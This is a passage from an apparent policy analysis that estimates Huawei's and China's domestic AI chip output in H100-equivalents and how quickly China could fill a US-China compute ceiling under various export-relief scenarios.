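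Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 understates what China could make domestically, because it leaves out the 950PR, the version of Huawei's chip with slower memory. In 2026, Chinese HBM is enough for only 240,000 chips, or 0.12 million H100e. Huawei's 750,000 units of the 950PR add 0.38 million H100e, and their memory could also come from Chinese factories. Wholly domestic output that year could therefore be about 0.5 million H100e, about four times what Chinese HBM alone would allow.

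The forecast for 2030 is much rougher, as Epoch AI acknowledges. It assumes that Chinese factories will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Some analysts expect 1.4 million wafers a month. The forecast also assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, a chip without published specifications. If each generation doubles the performance of the last, a 980 would equal about 4 H100e, and Huawei would have to make 3 to 4.5 million of them.

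### How earlier forecasts turned out

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Epoch AI later estimated the year's output at 800,000. Other forecasts were wrong by as much, and some were too high.

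| Year | Forecast or early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, a reported figure that Epoch AI cited | 507,000 Ascends (Patel and colleagues) |
| 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascends (Commerce Department) | 800,000 (Epoch AI) |
| 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs on Chinese HBM (Patel and colleagues) | 1.5 million Ascends on all kinds of memory (Epoch AI) |
| 2026 | "A few million" 910Cs (White House officials) | 430,000 910Cs (Epoch AI) |

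The later figures are also estimates, and even the one for 2025 is open to dispute. Patel and colleagues put that year's output at 805,000 chips, but this is weak confirmation of Epoch AI's number because Epoch AI gets much of its supply data from SemiAnalysis. Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to use up to 1 million dies in 2025 and to make about 300,000 910Cs. That would leave enough dies for at most 400,000 single-die chips, or 700,000 chips in all. Patel and colleagues' mix has more than twice as many 910Cs and would need nearly 1.5 million dies. Bloomberg's figures come to about 0.37 million H100e, and Patel and colleagues' to about 0.55 million. If either account is right, the Commerce Department's figure was too low, because the 910Cs alone exceed it.

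It is less clear how badly the Department misjudged China's own industry. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". If he meant chips made entirely from Chinese parts, the figure was probably too high, since nearly every Ascend that year used foreign memory.

Whether the Department underestimated SMIC's output of logic dies depends on who made the dies in Huawei's chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. If they were right, SMIC's output was several times the Department's estimate. But McGuire thinks TSMC may have made nearly all the dies in Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs. In that case, the Department's main mistake was leaving out a stockpile of TSMC dies. That would be surprising, because reports of nearly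 3 million illicit TSMC dies were already public by April 2025.

Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's current estimate of 240,000. The total is higher because it includes another 1.26 million chips that use slower memory, smuggled HBM or the last of the foreign stockpile. Patel and colleagues either excluded these sources or expected them to run out sooner.

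The estimate of "a few million" 910Cs reportedly influenced Washington's decision to allow sales of the H200. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) objected that the 910C's main components came from Taiwan and South Korea, and doubted that China could make the chip at scale, "or even at all". The committee opposed the sales, so it had a reason to play down Huawei's capacity, but it was right about the components. The officials' figure was much too high. If "a few million" means at least 2 million, it was nearly five times Epoch AI's current estimate. Six months earlier, the US government's estimate had been much too low.

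The Department's forecast was too low by a factor of four in 2025, but multiplying every forecast by four would be a mistake, because most of the extra chips that year depended on foreign parts that Huawei has since used up. With the 950PR, however, Huawei got around the HBM shortage using a method that analysts had dismissed and that Chinese factories can repeat.

### Output compared with a fixed ceiling

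Most of these analysts compare Huawei with Nvidia because they wanted to know whether Huawei could compete. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI puts the share below 4 percent in 2026. Adamson and colleagues instead compare the two countries, and estimate that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China.

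A ceiling would stop one side from getting further ahead, so those measures, though reasonable for a race, don't show how long China would take to reach the limit. Once the United States reached it, further Nvidia production could only replace old American chips or go to other countries. China's timing would depend on its own output and how far below the limit it still was.

In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 2 million H100e in 2027. That is a tiny fraction of Nvidia's output, but a country that already had 2 million H100e could double its stock with it and fill a ceiling of 4 million in about a year. McGuire also argues that even if Huawei increased chip production a hundredfold, it would make less than half as much compute as Nvidia in 2027. A hundredfold increase on his median figure of 400,000 chips would be 40 million Ascend 950s, or 20 million H100e, which is more than the whole American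 stock at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's ratios also don't show how fast Huawei's own output grows. With only Chinese HBM, that output grows about eightfold in H100e from 2026 to 2028, while its ratio to Nvidia's only doubles, from about one two-hundredth to one hundredth.

Nvidia's output would still matter before the ceiling took effect, particularly if negotiators set the ceiling equal to the American stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and projects roughly similar growth in 2026, although it also gives a range of two- to threefold. If the American stock of about 16 million H100e grew within that range, it would reach 31 to 47 million by the end of 2026. The calculations below use 40 million.

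Those figures count chips that companies have sold. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide were in operation at the end of 2025, because data centres take time to install them. A treaty that counted only chips in operation would therefore put the American stock on that date nearer 13 million.

### Three paths for Chinese output

The calculation uses the earlier stock equation and assumes that China starts with 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, retires 10 percent of its stock a year and imports nothing. Leaving out legal imports is fairly realistic for early 2026, since Feith notes that China had received none of the newly approved H200s by April.

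The next table gives Huawei's annual output in millions of H100e. Asterisks mark interpolated or assumed numbers, which no analyst has published.

| Year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| 2027 | 0.4* | 0.8* | 2.0 |
| 2028 | 1.0 | 1.4* | 3.9* |
| 2029 | 1.5* | 2.9* | 7.7* |
| 2030 | 2.25* | 6.0* | 15 |

The low path begins with McGuire's median case for 2026. It then follows Epoch AI's forecast for Chinese HBM alone, as if Huawei stopped making chips with slower memory. The 2027 figure is an interpolation based on CXMT's expected wafer capacity. After 2028, output grows by 50 percent a year.

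The central path starts with Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. For 2027 and 2028, it adds 0.4 million H100e a year to the output that Chinese HBM allows, assuming Huawei keeps making about 750,000 950PRs a year. Output falls slightly in 2027 because the foreign stockpile is gone. The 2030 figure scales down Epoch AI's forecast, which assumes that China's HBM capacity grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Epoch AI considers tenfold growth reasonable for CXMT, which would lower the bottom of its forecast range from 12 million to 6.7 million. The central path uses 6 million because factories would not run at their December rate all year.

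The high path uses McGuire's high case for 2026 and 2027 and the middle of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Output would have to nearly double every year to connect these estimates.

By ChinaTalk's count, other Chinese designers have made nearly 30 percent as much compute as Huawei to date, so the calculation adds 30 percent to Huawei's output every year. This adds about 0.26 million H100e in 2026 on the central path. Cambricon could supply half of this if it met its target of 500,000 chips, at about 0.26 H100e each. TrendForce doubts that it will (*Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup*, 2025), because too many companies want the same SMIC production lines. Other designers' share could rise later, since Epoch AI expects them to receive more of CXMT's HBM each year.

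These assumptions give the following stocks, in millions of H100e.

| End of year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 2027 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 2028 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 2029 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 19.2 |
| 2030 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 36.8 |

The next table shows when China would reach each ceiling. Dates after 2030 depend on the further assumption that output grows by 50 percent a year on every path.

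| Ceiling | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million H100e | Early 2029 | Early 2028 | Early 2027 |
| 16 million (US stock, end of 2025) | Late 2032 | Early 2031 | Second half of 2029 |
| 40 million (US stock, end of 2026) | Early 2035 | End of 2032 | Early 2031 |

China could therefore fill the lowest ceiling, 4 million H100e, within a few years even if its chip industry did badly. However, Google alone had roughly that much compute in operation at the end of 2025. To comply, the United States would have to give up three-quarters of the chips it had then, or nine-tenths of those it will probably have by the end of 2026.

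How much of the room under the higher ceilings China could use depends on how long the agreement lasts. If an agreement began in January 2027 with a ceiling of 16 million, China would fill about 42 percent of its headroom in three years on the central path, and all of it in a little over four. Under a ceiling of 40 million, it would fill only 15 percent in three years and 61 percent in five.

Raising the ceiling from 16 million to 40 million H100e adds only about two years to the central fill time, because Chinese factories would be producing far more by then. Once China reached 16 million, it would need only about 1.6 million new H100e a year to replace retired chips, while its factories would make nearly 12 million in 2031. A ceiling that was at first out of China's reach could therefore, within a few years, hold its stock well below what its factories could supply. Negotiators who expected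 the central path would have to consider both the years before China reached the ceiling and the years after.

### What would change the dates

The central fill dates respond very differently to different errors. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the central path | 4 million | 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | Early 2028 | Early 2031 |
| No chips retire | Late 2027 | Late 2030 |
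| 20 percent retire each year | Mid-2028 | Spring 2031 |
| China starts with 2.9 million H100e | Mid-2027 | Early 2031 |
| Other designers add 50 percent to Huawei's output | End of 2027 | Late 2030 |
| Growth after 2027 comes a year late | Mid-2028 | Early 2032 |
| Output in 2030 is half as large | Early 2028 | Early 2032 |
| Output stays at its 2028 level | Early 2028 | About 2045 |

When China would reach the lowest ceiling depends mainly on how much compute it already has. If smugglers have brought in as much as Epoch AI's upper estimate, China could reach 4 million H100e well before 2028. If they also delivered another 480,000 H100e in 2026, as they did the year before, the central date would move to late 2027. These differences would hardly matter by 2030, because most of the chips would be new.

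How soon China would reach the 16 million ceiling depends far more on growth in output than on anything else. If output stopped growing in 2028, China would make about 1.8 million H100e a year, counting chips from every designer, and would reach the ceiling around 2045. Its stock would level off at about 18 million, so it would never reach 40 million. Retirement matters less than in the earlier examples with constant output, because few chips wear out in 2030 compared with the number made that year.

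Exporting chips would slightly delay China in filling the ceiling. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, and chips it sold there would not add to China's stock if the treaty counted chips by owner or location. If the treaty counted only working chips, a three-month installation time in Chinese data centres would also push each date back by about three months.

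The central path is most reliable for the next two years. About half of the stock it projects for the end of 2030 comes from that year's production, which depends on factories China has not yet built and a chip Huawei has not yet described. "Early 2031" could therefore mean any time between 2029 and 2033.

### Could China scale faster?

Huawei is ahead of its published schedule. In September 2026 it moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and said the 960PR would follow in the third quarter. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the 960 doubles the performance of the previous generation, and that the 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029. It also reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 of Huawei's 910C systems. If each has the standard 384 chips, they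 contain at least 384,000 910Cs, so Huawei can deliver these systems in quantity.

China is also planning far more factory capacity. The target is 100,000 advanced wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two plants that could eventually exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines. Patel and colleagues think SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if its most advanced lines made nothing else.

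A better reason to expect faster growth is that a ceiling would change what China needs to make. If inspectors counted only arithmetic speed, Beijing could avoid most of the HBM shortage by ordering very large numbers of 950PRs. At the logic and memory rates above, making 12 million of these chips a year would take about 40,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers and 130,000 DRAM wafers a month. That much DRAM is 30 percent of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to have at the end of 2027. The chips would add up to 6 million H100e a year before packaging losses.

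If production on that scale began in 2028, China would reach 16 million H100e in spring 2030, or early 2031 if a fifth of the packages failed. So even a crash programme would bring the central date forward by less than a year. But it would give China 8 or 9 million H100e at the end of 2028 instead of 5 million, which could matter a lot in a short agreement. The drawbacks would be a stock of chips that are poor at generating text and less ordinary memory for CXMT to sell at very high margins.

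This programme would also need 40,000 advanced wafers a month, which may be far more than China has. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, that would be half of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2027. If Nikkei Asia's figure of under 20,000 for early 2026 is closer, SMIC would have to more than double its output first. Bloomberg's sources said Chinese companies could not realistically triple their overall chip production in 2026, partly because of disappointing yields.

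The same limit makes the high path doubtful. Because SMIC's transistor density is improving slowly, Huawei's new chip generations get most of their extra performance from more silicon in each package. A chip with twice the performance therefore uses nearly twice the wafer area, so launching new chips sooner adds little compute per wafer.

At the earlier rule of thumb of 1.5 million H100e a year from 10,000 wafers a month, the output of all Chinese designers would need this much advanced capacity:

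| | Chinese output, H100e | Advanced wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Central path, 2030 | 7.8 million | 52,000 |
| High path, 2029 | 10 million | 67,000 |
| High path, 2030 | 19.5 million | 130,000 |

The high path would need more wafers in 2030 than the 100,000 that China hopes to have within two years, and phone processors would need some of those too. Denser circuits and half as many defects would cut the requirement to about 64,000. China could then meet that requirement, but only if SMIC expanded, its yields improved and CXMT increased HBM production very quickly, all by 2030. Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the limit through 2028, and describes its forecasts for those years as upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

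The central path needs less from SMIC, but CXMT's HBM is already behind schedule and some of SMIC's new equipment is slow to arrive. A one-year delay therefore seems at least as likely as a one-year gain, and with that delay domestic output would fill the 16 million ceiling in 2031 or 2032.

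## What relief on chips, memory or chipmaking tools would add

Relief would help China most in the first years of an agreement, while its own factories are still small. The examples below use the central path for Chinese output and a ceiling of 16 million H100e that takes effect in January 2027, when China would hold about 2.9 million. Without relief, China would reach the ceiling in late January 2031. Nobody can forecast the date that precisely, but the differences between the dates show how much sooner China would reach the ceiling with each kind of relief.

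### Finished chips

Washington has already offered some relief on finished chips. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security covers the H200 and other chips below two performance limits. Total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, must be below 21,000. At 8 bits, that limit is 2,625 trillion operations per second, or about 1.3 H100e. Memory bandwidth must be below 6.5 terabytes per second, and the H200 has 4.8. A chip must also have been on sale to American customers in January 2026, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit the limits.

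The rule also caps exports of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Tan think this could still allow as many as 2 million H200s, about as much compute as China had at the end of 2025. But the cap will stop growing once American customers stop buying H200s, so the rule permits something closer to one large delivery than a yearly supply.

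A 25 percent levy on these sales comes from a separate presidential proclamation, which Covington describes as imposing a duty on US imports of certain advanced chips. The duty affects sales to China because the Bureau requires samples from every shipment to be tested in the United States by an American laboratory. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States first, where they incur the duty.

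Few of the licensed chips are running in China. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Each company may buy up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), so the licences could cover as many as 1 million. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August.

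CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, cites anonymous sources who said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means five, they obtained about 50,000 chips in total, less than 2 percent of the compute China will probably hold at the end of 2026. The sources said another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports.

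The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of Hopper products, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that paid for 600,000 chips, each cost $4,000. CNA implies that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy only 64,000 chips. The stockpile may be much smaller than reported, or Nvidia may not yet have recorded all the sales. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong can't power the chips held there. Running 600,000 of them would take about 600 megawatts.

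Nvidia then told investors on 17 November that it had stopped sending licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, was not running the company at the time but returned after 11 days, so shipments may resume. Also in November, President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). About 300,000 Blackwell B200s would add as much arithmetic speed as 750,000 H200s.

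The next table adds 750,000 or 3 million H200s to the central path, counting each as 1 H100e. The lower figure is a round number between the reported Hong Kong stockpile and the most the licences could cover. The higher figure comes from McGuire, who used it to estimate the effect of large-scale exports.

| H200s imported | Headroom filled by end of 2028 | Headroom filled by end of 2029 | Ceiling reached |
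|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 42% | Late January 2031 |
| 750,000 in 2027 | 22% | 46% | Early January 2031 |
| 3 million in 2027 | 38% | 60% | Early October 2030 |
| 750,000 a year, 2027 to 2030 | 28% | 57% | Late September 2030 |
| 3 million a year from 2027 | 60% | 100% | Late November 2029 |

A delivery of 750,000 H200s would add almost as much compute as Huawei's whole output in 2026, but it would bring the fill date forward by only about three weeks. By the end of 2030, only about 550,000 of those chips would still be working, and on the central path Chinese factories would be adding that much compute every three weeks.

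Imports matter much more if the agreement is short or the ceiling is low. If the agreement collapsed at the end of 2028, a delivery of 3 million H200s would have more than doubled the share of the headroom China had used by then. Under a ceiling of 4 million H100e, China would reach the ceiling in September 2027 with 750,000 imported H200s, instead of March 2028 without them.

McGuire estimates that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. This is consistent with the central path, in which Chinese output first exceeds 3 million H100e in 2029. But he wrote before the January rule, and 3 million is 50% more than the volume cap might allow.

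McGuire also points out that four large Chinese companies could each build a data centre with 750,000 of the 3 million chips, nearly three times the size of the largest one operating when he wrote. H200s are better for training than anything China makes in quantity, so a delivery that hardly changed the fill date could still change which models Chinese companies can train.

US export controls already allow the sale of some foreign chips to China. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the controls. McGuire puts the H200 at nine times the processing performance that the controls otherwise allow. If the cards are at that limit, 3 million of them would add about 330,000 H100e. The central path does not include this addition.

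The US government can quickly stop future shipments, but it can't take back chips already delivered. If 10 percent of the remaining chips were retired each year, 59 percent of those delivered would still be working after five years.

Imports might also slow China's own chip industry, which is one reason the Trump administration gave for allowing them. Rhodium Group's July 2025 analysis, *Back to the Future*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as hoping to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Rhodium doubts this will work, because Chinese companies have seen Washington cut off supplies before and would keep investing in Huawei in case it happens again. And if Washington allows exports of better chips whenever China's own chips improve, Beijing has another reason to fund the improvements.

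A ceiling would make imports less attractive to Huawei, which makes Ascend chips. In an open market, a Chinese company can buy both an H200 and an Ascend, but under a ceiling, each H200 takes up room that an Ascend could have filled later. Imports would also fill the room sooner, after which China would need only replacement chips. Beijing already holds back H200 purchases to limit its dependence on American technology, and a ceiling would give it another reason to do so.

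### High-bandwidth memory

Foreign HBM could add more compute than the H200 rule does, but only if SMIC has advanced wafers to spare. By the earlier rule of thumb, 10,000 wafers a month provide the logic for 3 million Ascend 950s a year. With foreign memory and a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei would get 2.4 million working chips, or 1.2 million H100e.

If SemiAnalysis's forecast is right, SMIC would have about 40,000 spare wafers a month at the end of 2026, enough for 4.8 million H100e a year. If Nikkei Asia's figure is right, SMIC would have no spare wafers, and Huawei could use foreign HBM to make 950DTs instead of the slower 950PRs without changing China's total in H100e. Memory relief could therefore add several times Huawei's present output or, by the treaty's measure, nothing. American negotiators would want a good estimate of SMIC's capacity before offering that relief.

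Memory makers might also have little memory to sell. Making 950DTs from 10,000 wafers a month would take 12 million 24 GB memory stacks a year, nearly 40 percent more memory than China stockpiled before the controls. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which opposes the H200 sales, reports that all three major HBM suppliers have warned that demand exceeds supply in 2026. Chinese companies would have to outbid Nvidia and its rivals for HBM.

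The same memory also produces less compute in a Chinese chip. An H200 has 141 GB and counts as 1 H100e. Two 950DTs also count as 1 H100e but together use 192 GB, or 240 GB including memory lost in packaging. A government that wanted to fill a ceiling quickly would do better to buy its HBM inside American chips, though buying it separately makes more sense if the government wants work for its own factories.

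Memory relief could take effect within months if Huawei has a stockpile of finished logic dies, because they would only need packaging. Otherwise SMIC would have to make the dies first, and its wafers currently take about eight months to become packaged chips. If foreign memory supported an extra 1.2 million H100e a year from the start of 2028, China would reach the 16 million ceiling in early September 2030, about five months sooner than without relief.

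Withdrawing relief on memory would take effect slowly, because buyers can stockpile it, as Chinese companies did before the 2024 controls. Washington could shorten the delay by licensing memory in small batches and approving each batch only after inspectors had counted the chips made with the previous one.

Memory relief would help SMIC, which would make more dies and probably improve its yields with practice. CXMT, however, would have less reason to develop HBM, especially while it earns much more from ordinary memory. If Washington later restored the ban, China might be further from making its own HBM than if it had never received relief.

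### Chipmaking tools

China can still buy many foreign chipmaking tools. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling China EUV machines since 2019 and the most advanced DUV machines since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP complains that many other controls apply only to certain Chinese chipmakers, so suppliers can ship the same tools anywhere else in the country. It reports that China spent $38 billion on products and services from the main foreign toolmakers in 2024, and that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

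Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Many of these machines make older chips for cars and consumer electronics. The House committee reports that Huali, a chipmaker preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai, was not on the Entity List and could buy its equipment before it faced any restriction.

Relief would therefore mean letting SMIC and Huawei's factories buy tools that other Chinese factories can already get, or letting China buy the top DUV machines and EUV. The first would mainly increase the number of wafers they could process, while EUV could increase what they get from each wafer. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography tools at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. If better tools closed that gap, SMIC would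 get twice as many working dies from the same number of wafers, even without denser circuits.

Relief on chipmaking tools in January 2027 would probably have little effect on China's compute stock before 2029 or 2030, because SMIC already waits more than 24 months for some equipment. EUV tools would take longer to have an effect because no Chinese factory has used them in production.

The benefit would then grow every year. The next table assumes that tool relief raises Chinese output by 50 percent from 2030, and that memory production keeps up. No analyst has published such an estimate, so the last row is only an illustration.

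| Relief | 16 million reached | 40 million reached | If Washington withdrew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Late January 2031 | Mid-December 2032 | |
| 3 million H200s in 2027 | Early October 2030 | Early November 2032 | Delivered chips stay and slowly wear out |
| Foreign memory for 1.2 million H100e a year from 2028 | Early September 2030 | Late August 2032 | Output falls after buyers use up their stock |
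| Tools that raise output by 50% from 2030 | Mid-September 2030 | Late March 2032 | Machines stay, but foreign servicing can stop |

Under the lower ceiling, the three kinds of relief would save about the same amount of time. Under the higher one, relief on tools would save almost nine months, while the H200s would save little more than one month. Relief on tools would also be the hardest to undo, since China could keep making chips with them for many years.

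Washington's main leverage over chipmaking tools already in China is servicing, because advanced tools need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. That may overstate the effect. The House committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories have used second-hand components and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to sustain 7 nm production.

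A servicing ban could also help Chinese toolmakers. A lithography specialist who writes under a pseudonym told Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them. According to the broker Bernstein, Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Selling China more foreign tools would presumably slow that growth, just as memory imports would slow CXMT's.

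Congress is moving away from relief on tools. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would extend the controls to many more DUV machines and apply them to all of China. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version would give US diplomats 150 days to persuade allies to adopt similar restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension. If the diplomats failed and further delay would seriously harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign companies' equipment itself. Servicing machines in designated Chinese factories would require a licence, which the Department would normally refuse.

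The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over foreign companies unacceptable, and its foreign minister said in November that he wanted to make sure it did not pass. ASML's chief financial officer estimates that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+. Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which almost always passes. As of early December, Congress had not decided.

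If the bill became law that month and the allies used all the time allowed, the new controls would take effect around August 2027. American negotiators could then offer China relief that only restored what it can buy now. Even without the bill, tools look like the least likely concession. Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to keep the tool controls while relaxing the chip controls, partly because Nvidia benefits when Huawei can't expand.

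### The dispute in Washington over trading relief for an agreement

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. He prefers narrow talks about extreme risks, such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. Easing controls in return for an equal compute ceiling would be a somewhat different trade, because China would accept a limit that inspectors could check by counting. Singer would probably still oppose it, since he also considers a grand bargain on AI unrealistic and undesirable.

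McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States should tighten its controls during any talks and keep them off the agenda. He thinks China is about eight months behind in AI and won't accept serious limits while it believes it can catch up. Tighter controls could widen the gap to 18–24 months, and Beijing might then value an agreement that restrained the United States even slightly. On this view, relief makes a good agreement less likely because it reduces China's need for one. But McGuire also thinks any agreement limiting China's progress would be impossible to verify, and if so, an equal ceiling would fail with or without relief.

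Others would allow exports but control the balance of compute between the countries. Phillips-Robins and Tan, who also work at Carnegie, suggest selling China chips no better than its own and aiming for an American advantage of about 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1. His committee supports the SCALE Act, a bill that would tie exports to what China can already make at scale. Rhodium Group calls this general approach a "sliding scale" and doubts it would be stable.

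A fixed ratio is incompatible with an equal ceiling. If the United States held 16 million H100e, a ratio of 9 to 1 would allow China about 1.8 million, less than it already has. If the United States held 40 million, the ratio would allow China 4.4 million. China would have room to import 1.5 million H100e in January 2027, but on the central path its own factories would use up that room by the middle of 2028. After that, the ratio would keep falling however few chips Washington sold. Washington could still use the method to set a yearly quota based on how much room China had left.

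The case against selling China finished chips is weaker under the ceiling, because the ceiling limits how many chips China can add to its own production, while an open race does not. Under the ceiling, 3 million H200s would put China 3 million H100e ahead of where it would otherwise be at the end of 2027, but only 0.6 million ahead at the end of 2030 and not ahead at all by February 2031. Imported chips would also be easier to count than Chinese ones, because inspectors could check them against Nvidia's sales records.

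Once the United States reached the ceiling, it would need only replacement chips, which would take a small fraction of Nvidia's output. That would also weaken the House committee's complaint that each H200 uses memory and packaging capacity that American companies need.

But a limit on China's stock of chips would not limit its capacity to make them. With the tool relief in the table, Chinese companies could make about 17.5 million H100e in 2031, while China would need less than a tenth of that to keep its stock at 16 million. They could export the rest or leave the spare production lines idle. If the agreement then ended, China could double its stock in about a year.

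Opponents can also point out that if China left the agreement, it would keep whatever it had received. Suppose it imported 3 million H200s in 2027 and left at the end of 2029. About 2.4 million would still be working, and China would hold 10.8 million H100e instead of 8.4 million. That is a real gain, but at its 2026 production rate Nvidia would match it in less than six weeks, if Nvidia and its suppliers had not cut capacity while the ceiling held down American demand.

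Washington could reduce the risk by delivering chips in instalments. In the first table, 750,000 H200s a year would bring China to the ceiling at about the same time as 3 million delivered at the start, partly because fewer would have worn out. If China left after one year, it would have received only a quarter of the chips. Tools are harder to deliver this way because a factory needs a complete production line before it can make anything. If China left after the line was running, Washington could refuse to service the machines, but China might still get a year or more of good production.

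## What a ceiling is worth to a state that cannot reach it

Room that China cannot fill looks like a poor reward for accepting inspections and a limit. The argument that it is no reward at all runs as follows:

1. A state values permission only for what it can build.
2. Without relief, China cannot build up to the ceiling in time.
3. So the headroom gives China nothing.

Premise 2 depends on how long the agreement lasts. If Chinese output follows the central path, China would still have more than half of its headroom empty after three years under a ceiling of 16 million H100e, but ten years would be enough to fill even a ceiling of 40 million. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion goes too far. The argument shows at most that the headroom China could not fill is worthless, and China would still benefit from the rest.

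Premise 1 is more doubtful. A government could have at least four other reasons to want a ceiling it can't reach, though there is a serious objection to each.

### The ceiling also stops the United States

Suppose the United States has 20 million H100e and China has 2 million, a ratio of 10 to 1. If the treaty freezes the American stock while China doubles its own, the ratio falls to 5 to 1, although China has added only 2 million H100e and is still far below the ceiling. Without the treaty, the United States might have tripled its stock in the same period, as the world did in 2025, which would have raised the ratio to 15 to 1.

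The next table repeats the comparison with the central path for China and an American stock of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. The last column assumes that the American stock would double every year without a ceiling. Doubling is the low end of Epoch AI's range for growth in the world's stock in 2026.

| End of year | China's stock | Ratio if the US is frozen | Ratio if the US doubles yearly |
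|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.9 million | 14 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 2027 | 3.7 million | 11 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 2028 | 5.1 million | 8 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| 2029 | 8.4 million | 5 to 1 | 38 to 1 |

By this measure, China would gain a great deal from a ceiling even while using little of the room under it. The ratio makes the gain look larger than it is, because the US lead over China would shrink only from 37 million H100e at the start to about 32 million at the end of 2029. Without the freeze, however, the lead would grow to more than 300 million.

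The objection is that this gain would come from the limit on the United States, not from China's own unused room. If the treaty froze the United States at 40 million H100e but allowed China only 10 million, every ratio in the table would be the same as under an equal ceiling of 40 million, because on the central path China would not reach 10 million until 2030.

This objection seems correct, but accepting it means accepting that a ceiling can be valuable to a state that can't reach it. The objection also suggests that China should bargain for a limit close to the amount of compute the US already has, not a higher one.

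### Room in case Chinese output surprises everyone

Forecasts of Chinese chip production have been badly wrong before. If the Chinese government can't predict how many chips its own factories will make, it might want the right to build up to a ceiling it doesn't expect to reach.

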